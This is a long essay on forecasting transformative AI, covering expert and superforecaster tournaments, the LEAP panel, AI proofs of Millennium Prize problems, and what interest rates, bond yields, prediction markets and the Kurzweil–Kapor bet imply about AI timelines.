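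By February 2026, Alexander saw no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected. Developers had made most of their progress by scaling up and refining existing methods, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also said her date was too late, and on present evidence he was right about that.

The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, blamed the model for leading a major funder to act as though there were decades to spare. Several people who knew the funder replied that much of its grant-making had been aimed at earlier dates. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky's own remarks implied that AI able to destroy humanity would arrive around 2028 to 2030, and that Cotra would look better than he did if it came after 2037. He answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish a wrong estimate. But Crox and Hobbhahn could find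 the mistake only because the estimate was explicit.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the settings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, had changed each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He had called her report the best thing ever written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

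A reader of Alexander's post suspected that this had happened to Cotra, and that if her figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little room to choose. That is a defense of her growth rate, but she had far more freedom in choosing the training requirement, and Kokotajlo moved the median by 20 years mostly by changing that. Alexander concluded that misjudging one parameter ruined an otherwise very good model. His conclusion holds for the inputs people can measure, but nobody can yet say whether Cotra's training requirement was right, because no one has trained a transformative AI.

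## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panel that followed it

Cotra chose most of her model's settings herself, and critics argued about them for years. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked many people the same questions and paid them to argue and to be accurate. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and participants also forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's model. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which sends several hundred experts questions about AI roughly once a month and is due to run until 2028.

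### The tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results in 2025, it counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its earlier *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but the later count is probably right.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win money for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the most distant dates, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

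Experts and superforecasters ended almost as far apart as they had started. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, with the widest disagreement over AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

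The format may explain some of this. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details had faded. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind in a comment thread. A reader of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

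### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about what AI could do, and both groups had been too cautious on all of them. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
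| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That score would have earned a pupil a gold medal. The forecasts were made in October 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. This one result favours the experts over the superforecasters by 3.7 to 1.

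The averages look worse than they are. Assuming each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and would average 50%. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would average the experts' 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and the superforecasters' 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. But the results weren't independent, since the same advances in language models lay behind most of them. If the four had moved exactly together, the chances would be about one in four and one in ten. The superforecasters were therefore probably overconfident, while the experts may have been unlucky.

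### Equal on average

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain why the experts' advantage on AI didn't give them a better overall score. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

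Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The rules' success therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. For example, predicting no change would have been a very poor forecast for the Olympiad.

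Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical participant and one who does better than 84% of the others. Weak evidence suggested that the median beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend. Most participants were too cautious about AI, and a median can't correct an error that most people share, although it cancels out errors that differ from person to person.

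### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The 2024 results did not help readers choose between the groups' forecasts for 2100, although the institute had hoped they would. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The best short-run forecasters didn't clearly belong to either the worried or the unworried camp. The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run beliefs, because nobody knows yet whose long-run forecasts are accurate. The result therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over long periods.

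A modest relationship could also have escaped notice. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before it is statistically significant, and luck in the short-run scores makes any real correlation look smaller:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounted for 30% of the variation, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as only 0.15. The participants were also similarly accurate, which makes it harder to tell what distinguishes the better ones.

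The best direct evidence on longer-range forecasting comes from world politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage in short-range forecasts.

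That is a modest reason to look at short-run results subject by subject, which on AI would favour the tournament's experts over its superforecasters. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change little from one decade to the next, such as borders and nuclear arsenals, whereas today's AI would have surprised most people in 2022.

### What 2030 will add

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, about 3,000 days after the forecasts. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight. The 5,000 days end on 9 July 2036, but the institute's next planned comparison after 2030 is in 2050.

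One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-ran the 2012–13 survey of AI researchers, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Because the question depends on a named judge, participants also had to forecast his standards.

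Other questions due in 2030 cover American spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and software's share of the American economy. The answers should show whether the experts were right only about test scores or also about AI's wider effects.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts chosen to resemble the people governments consult. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

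For yes-or-no questions, the institute uses the Brier score. For quantities, panellists usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and each figure gets a penalty. If q is the forecast for percentile τ (written as a fraction) and x is the outcome,

penalty = τ × (x − q) if x is at least q, or (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is lower

Suppose a panellist's 25th percentile is two hours. The penalty is 0.75 if the outcome is one hour and 0.25 if it is three hours. The penalty is three times as large for the lower outcome because the panellist had said that an outcome below two hours was only a third as likely as one above. Like the Brier score, this penalty rewards people for reporting what they believe.

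The panellists disagree widely. Across the questions that let them express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Even so, the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, several of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

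### A median of 2050, if it happens

In spring 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that beats very good professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100. The median forecast in each group gave that an 80% chance.

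Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050, although medians from different questions don't combine exactly. 5,000 days after the survey closed is 18 January 2040, so the experts gave AGI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by then.

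One forecast in the same survey was tested much sooner. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software task that an AI can complete with a given success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was close to the experts'.

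The experts' answers also imply an abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, but their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which means doubling only about once every three years after 2026. Many probably hadn't compared their two answers, though a few may have expected progress to stall.

Something similar had happened in the winter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The advance was smaller than it sounds, but a model had still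 reached the score forecast for 2030 within weeks.

Panellists have twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, who had been more cautious about AI in 2022, shifted more. The institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, so these answers will never be scored.

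### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

The panel's most striking forecast so far was about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, panellists gave probabilities that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) has the experts' answers:

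| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving a Millennium Prize problem. More sceptical panellists thought that language models could recombine known techniques but not invent the concepts needed to solve these problems. One cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them.

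Many sceptics also relied on the historical record. A rate of one solution in 25 years gives a chance of about 4% a year, or 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' median. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, thought even this rate was too high, because the problems were about 100 years old on average. But any such rate comes from a period when only people were working on the problems.

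On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official version has four statements, A to D, and proving any one solves it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's AI agents proved C and D by showing that a fluid starting at rest can break down under a smooth outside force.

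About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, passed useful ideas between them, and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

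Some mathematicians felt that a solution with an outside force missed the point of the problem. Scientific American wrote that the problem was solved as written, but not as many experts imagine it. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic answered that objection with a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. On the same day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Lean's community certified it the next day, which meant that two of the six remaining problems had been solved in under three months.

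### Why the forecast may still resolve as "no"

For a yes, Murphy and colleagues require credible reports by the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Five mathematicians from the field then decide whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If the Clay institute issues no such report by the deadline, the answer is no.

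Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution until a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if releasing each proof counted as publishing it, the two years would end on 8 September 2028 for OpenAI's proof and 20 November 2028 for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both dates fall after the 2027 deadline but before the 2030 one.

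Applied to the two proofs, the panel's rules give this:

| Requirement | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The Clay institute reports a solution | Its two-year wait can't end before September 2028 | Its two-year wait can't end before November 2028 |
| AI found it or gave substantial help | Met: AI agents produced the proof | Met: Alpöge credits Claude |
| Five mathematicians judge the AI's part original, important and otherwise unlikely | Probably, with some argument about originality | Very probably |

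Originality could be a problem for the Navier–Stokes proof because, as Scientific American reports, Buckmaster credits the key ideas to the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. OpenAI also started its project after hearing rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, although it says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, and if it never publishes the proof in a suitable outlet, the Clay institute may never consider it.

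The panel's wording allows a more generous reading, because it mentions a report that someone has found a solution, not the award of a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that a computer check isn't enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. If they come to understand it and a similar statement follows before the end of 2027, a lenient judge could count that statement as a credible report.

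Mayland had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The wording will decide whether this attention to detail pays off:

| Forecaster | Brier score if 2027 resolves as no | If 2027 resolves as yes | If 2030 resolves as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
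| Mayland | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

On the strict reading, a panellist who thought AI would never do serious mathematics will get an excellent score for 2027. The 2030 score will better show who understood the technology. Under the two-year rule, a forecast of a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implied at least a 20% chance that someone would publish a solution by the end of 2028. The proofs appeared about two years before that.

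Metaculus forecasters were no better prepared. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that a paper appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### Predicting how a later panel will vote

When no published figure can settle a question, the expert panel's members judge the outcome themselves. In December 2030 they will vote on which of three descriptions best matches AI's abilities: a capable assistant ("slow progress"), an effective collaborator ("moderate progress"), or AI that can surpass the best human minds and workers ("rapid progress"). In 2025 panellists predicted each description's share of the vote. The experts' average prediction was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

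Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well give that candidate an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would.

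To turn a share into a probability, one has to know how the panel would vote in each case. If p is the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes,

expected share = p × (share if it wins) + (1 − p) × (share if it doesn't)

An expected share of 23% is then consistent with very different probabilities:

| Share for "rapid" if it wins | Share if it doesn't | Implied chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
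| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, initially defended the use of probabilities, citing research that uses a group's later judgement as a stand-in for the truth. That research supports using a panel as the judge, but the panel could still split its vote. The institute corrected the report by 2 December 2025, after another critic, who writes as titotal, had made the same criticism. According to the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI forecast doesn't have this problem, because panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

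Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can do half the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Someone who expected almost no progress had no suitable option, and calling so much progress "slow" might have led others to expect more. Murphy replied that panellists only had to choose the *best* match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

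Choosing the best match has become harder since then. In the slow scenario, scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people, which is no longer true in mathematics. In the rapid scenario, AI can compress years of research into days, as OpenAI's agents did with Navier–Stokes, but robots can also fix the plumbing in any home in the world, which they cannot yet do. If AI is still this much further ahead in mathematics than in robotics in December 2030, panellists' votes will depend largely on which field they think matters more.

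## Interest rates, prediction markets and bets

Forecasters on a panel or on Metaculus lose little if they are wrong about AI, but someone who lends money for 30 years can lose a great deal. Economists have therefore looked at long-term interest rates for signs of what lenders expect from AI. Other people trade contracts on AI or bet against each other.

### Why AI should raise interest rates

In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning returns after inflation, would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. Anyone can look up real rates because several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

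It starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth people expect, and ρ is their impatience, which includes the chance of dying. The parameter σ measures how much people dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. Rates should therefore rise whether investors think AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone.

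Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. If people are sure the economy will grow by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If they are sure it will grow by 30% a year, which is what Chow and colleagues mean by transformative AI that goes well, the rate is 31%. To illustrate the effect of extinction risk, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be gone next year. This person would expect to repay only $5 on average for a $10 loan at zero interest, so borrowing would look attractive until the rate reached 100%.

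Since nobody is sure, they also built a model with a chance of transformative AI in each year. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. The table shows how much various forecasts would add to the 30-year real rate:

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
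| 45% by 2043, close to Cotra's 2022 forecast | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The split between riches and extinction has little effect on the interest rate. In the Cotra row, the rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction goes from 0% to 100%.

At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% the year before. The model gives 2.8% even without AI, which is too high, so Chow and colleagues rely on the differences between its predictions instead of their level. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years, and not especially likely even within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

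Some evidence supports the link between interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added forecasters' inflation expectations from 89 countries and found much the same. But these economies were growing by a few per cent a year, and nobody has seen what rates do when people expect 30% growth. There is even less evidence on how extinction risk affects rates. The best evidence they found was about individuals, such as people in Malawi who saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

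As a by-product of their argument, Chow and colleagues forecast that American growth would average 2.6% a year for the ten years after 2022. They got this figure by taking their simplest regression "far too seriously", as they put it. The forecast will soon be easy to score, which would test whether interest rates predict ordinary growth but provide little evidence about AI.

### Rates since 2022

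Long-term real rates have risen a good deal. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, gives these monthly figures for the 30-year real yield, the return to someone who buys the bond and holds it:

| Month | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | −0.42% |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 1.60% |
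| December 2022 | 1.40% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| December 2025 | 2.58% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |

By August 2026 it was around 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Ten-year real yields also rose. They were 1.6% at the end of 2022. Investors bought new bonds at 2.438% in July 2026 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026), and the yield was 2.92% by 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

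The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.6 percentage points since December 2022. If AI explained the whole rise, and investors had initially expected no transformative AI, the model would now imply a little over a one in four chance of transformative AI by 2043. That is an upper limit, because the rise has many other possible explanations. The largest rise, of two points, came in the year before ChatGPT, and Chow and colleagues attribute it to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

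AI is probably behind some of the recent rise, but through heavy borrowing rather than the mechanism the argument describes. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the American government was running a deficit of about $1.9 trillion. When so many borrowers compete for savings, lenders can charge higher interest. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, confirms that the rise in ten-year rates since February was mostly in real rates. This rules out inflation as the main cause but doesn't separate the effect of borrowing for data centres from that of the deficit. The companies' borrowing shows that they expect AI to be profitable, but not that lenders expect the economy to grow by 30% a year.

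Halperin hasn't changed his mind. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he said the 30-year rate of 2.75% was high but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco. He thought one could use interest rates to rule out growth of 10 or 30% arriving soon, but hardly to detect growth of 5%.

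Growth of 30% has not arrived, so the investors of January 2023 have been right so far, but this is weak evidence. If one forecaster gave transformative AI a 50% chance by the end of 2032, spread evenly over the period, and another gave it no chance, nearly four years without it favour the second by only 1.3 to 1. The 5,000 days counted from January 2023 end in September 2036.

Betting against long-term inflation-linked bonds because of AI has worked better than the forecast behind the bet. Chow and colleagues estimated that a fund of these bonds would lose 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. The same rule of thumb implies that the fund has lost nearly 30% since the end of 2022, before counting the interest it paid. Someone who made this bet has probably made money, though AI may not be why the bonds fell.

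### Bond yields around model releases

A more direct approach is to look at how bond yields move when investors get news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for new model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields *fell* around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

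Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls around releases with changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes this large came up by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 trading days, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifted the yields in time but kept the release dates fixed, gave 8% and 15%. The effect may well be real, but it is not much larger than ordinary movements in yields. Ten-year real yields, for example, rose by 0.29 percentage points between 6 and 16 November 2026, nearly three times the average fall.

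They also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for general AI moved earlier or later afterwards. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which it moved earlier, which suggests that investors were reacting to AI progress rather than to something else that week. An earlier version of the study also found falls around releases in 2023 and 2024, so the pattern held when they added a large amount of new data.

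This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule implies if good news about AI means faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. On a simple reading, each release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or cut the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The second figure is hard to believe because it adds up to almost three points over 30 releases. Unless other news kept raising the chance, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of about 3%. Yields also rose by about a point over the whole period, so something else affected them more than the releases did.

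Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell after the release of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose after the release of open models, which anyone can download. If both results hold, the overall level of rates could hide these effects because they partly cancel out.

### Who sets the rate

Economists can explain falling yields without assuming that investors expect AI to disappoint, but their explanations also weaken the original argument. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built two models with opposite results for interest rates. In the first, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, and rates rise long before any breakthrough. In the second, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps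 from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

The disagreement is about who sets the price of safe bonds. If AI makes shareholders rich and leaves everyone else worried about their wages, those worried households will want to save more and will buy government bonds. Chow and colleagues had already considered this, and argued that prices reflect the wishes of the people with the most money, who would be the winners from AI, and that growth of 30% would almost certainly benefit everyone. That last claim seems plausible for growth of 30% but is much less clear for 11%, which would still be faster than any rich country has grown for long.

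Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. If growth came mostly as new things to buy, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save *more* to afford them.

A different objection is that nobody has much reason to correct the rate. According to *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, an investor who foresees transformative AI would gain little by betting on it, because the winnings would arrive when the investor is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The sensible response is to spend more now, but one person's spending doesn't move the bond market. Chow and colleagues answer that a trader doesn't have to wait for AI, only for other investors to change their minds. This is a good answer if those investors change their minds gradually. But if they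 notice only in the last few months, the trader could spend ten years paying for a position and have too little time to profit from it.

Government debt also makes interest rates harder to interpret. Lenders want more interest from a government they think may struggle to repay, and faster growth would bring in more tax. Good news about AI could therefore make American bonds safer and lower their yields, which is another possible explanation for what Andrews and Farboodi found. The same news might also raise yields through the Ramsey rule. The two effects could offset each other, so an unchanged rate could mean that investors expect either nothing from AI or a lot.

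Share prices avoid some of these problems. A fund manager who correctly predicts the demand for chips earns a profit within a year or two, while money is still worth having, so investors have a strong incentive to get relative share prices right. For a similar reason, Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value. But *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argues that AI could push share prices either up or down. Fear of extinction should lower them. Even rapid growth could lower them, if higher interest rates reduced the present value of future profits by more than growth raised it. An ordinary boom would also produce high prices for AI companies. Halperin thinks something like the late 1990s is quite possible, with AI companies making a lot of money but without 30% economic growth.

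### Contracts that pay out in 5,000 days

Prediction markets are more direct. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date, and people usually read the price as a probability, so a price of 30 cents means a 30% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money exchanges, have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a given date. These contracts depend on what a company says. A trader would have to decide whether Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" counts as an announcement, which has little to do with whether a machine can do a nurse's job.

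Long contracts have another problem, which is arithmetic. A dollar in 5,000 days is worth less than a dollar now, because money in a bank or a bond earns interest in the meantime:

value today = probability × $1 ÷ (1 + interest rate)^13.7

| Chance of paying $1 in 5,000 days | Value at 4% interest | Value at 5.12%, the ten-year US rate in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 cents | 50 cents |
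| 50% | 29 cents | 25 cents |
| 10% | 6 cents | 5 cents |

At current interest rates, a contract that is certain to pay out in 5,000 days is worth about half its payout today, which is the price people would expect for a contract with a 50% chance of paying out.

Dividing the market price by 0.58 doesn't reliably give the probability. Exchanges create contracts in pairs, a "yes" and a "no", and the two buyers together have to put up the whole dollar. Two people who both think the chance is 50% would pay only 29 cents each, 42 cents short of the dollar, so they wouldn't trade. At 4% interest, two traders who mean to hold until the end have to disagree by at least 71 percentage points for a bet to be worthwhile to both. Someone at 90% could trade with someone at 10%, but 80% and 20% would be too close.

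Wrong prices can therefore last. A trader who was certain that AGI would not arrive within 5,000 days would still pay no more than 58 cents for "no", so this trader would not correct a "yes" price of 40 cents, at which "no" costs about 60 cents. Traders can sell early, which reduces the problem in practice, but then they are partly betting on what the next buyer will think.

Paying interest on stakes solves most of this. Suppose the exchange pays 4% and a trader spends 50 cents on a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1. After 5,000 days the trader has 36 cents in interest and, on average, 50 cents from the contract. That matches the 86 cents the bond would have given, so even small disagreements are worth trading on, and the price can be read as a probability again. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024. Interest doesn't help with extinction or abundance, though. If a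 dollar is worth little in the worlds where AGI arrives, traders will still pay too little for "yes".

Chow and colleagues would prefer markets in long-run economic growth, such as bonds whose payments depend on the size of the economy. Such markets would need no definition of AGI or panel of judges. Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, where no real money is at stake, have differed widely on an event whose rules are fixed. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. Three months later, the forecast for the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) was 85%.

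### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Kurzweil made that bet in 2002 with Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules they agreed on. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the $20,000 at stake goes to a charity the winner chooses.

The test is much harder than the five-minute chat test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and it has to rank level with or above at least two of the three people in the judges' rankings. A session includes at least three such trials. As of December 2026, no computer has passed under these rules. Today's systems might well manage the conversation, but two hours give a judge far more time to identify them as computers.

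The long rules have already been useful, because vaguer ones might have led to a lasting dispute between Kurzweil and Kapor over a claim made in 2014. That year, the makers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman said it had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil tried the chatbot and found it lacking, although he stood to gain from a pass. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

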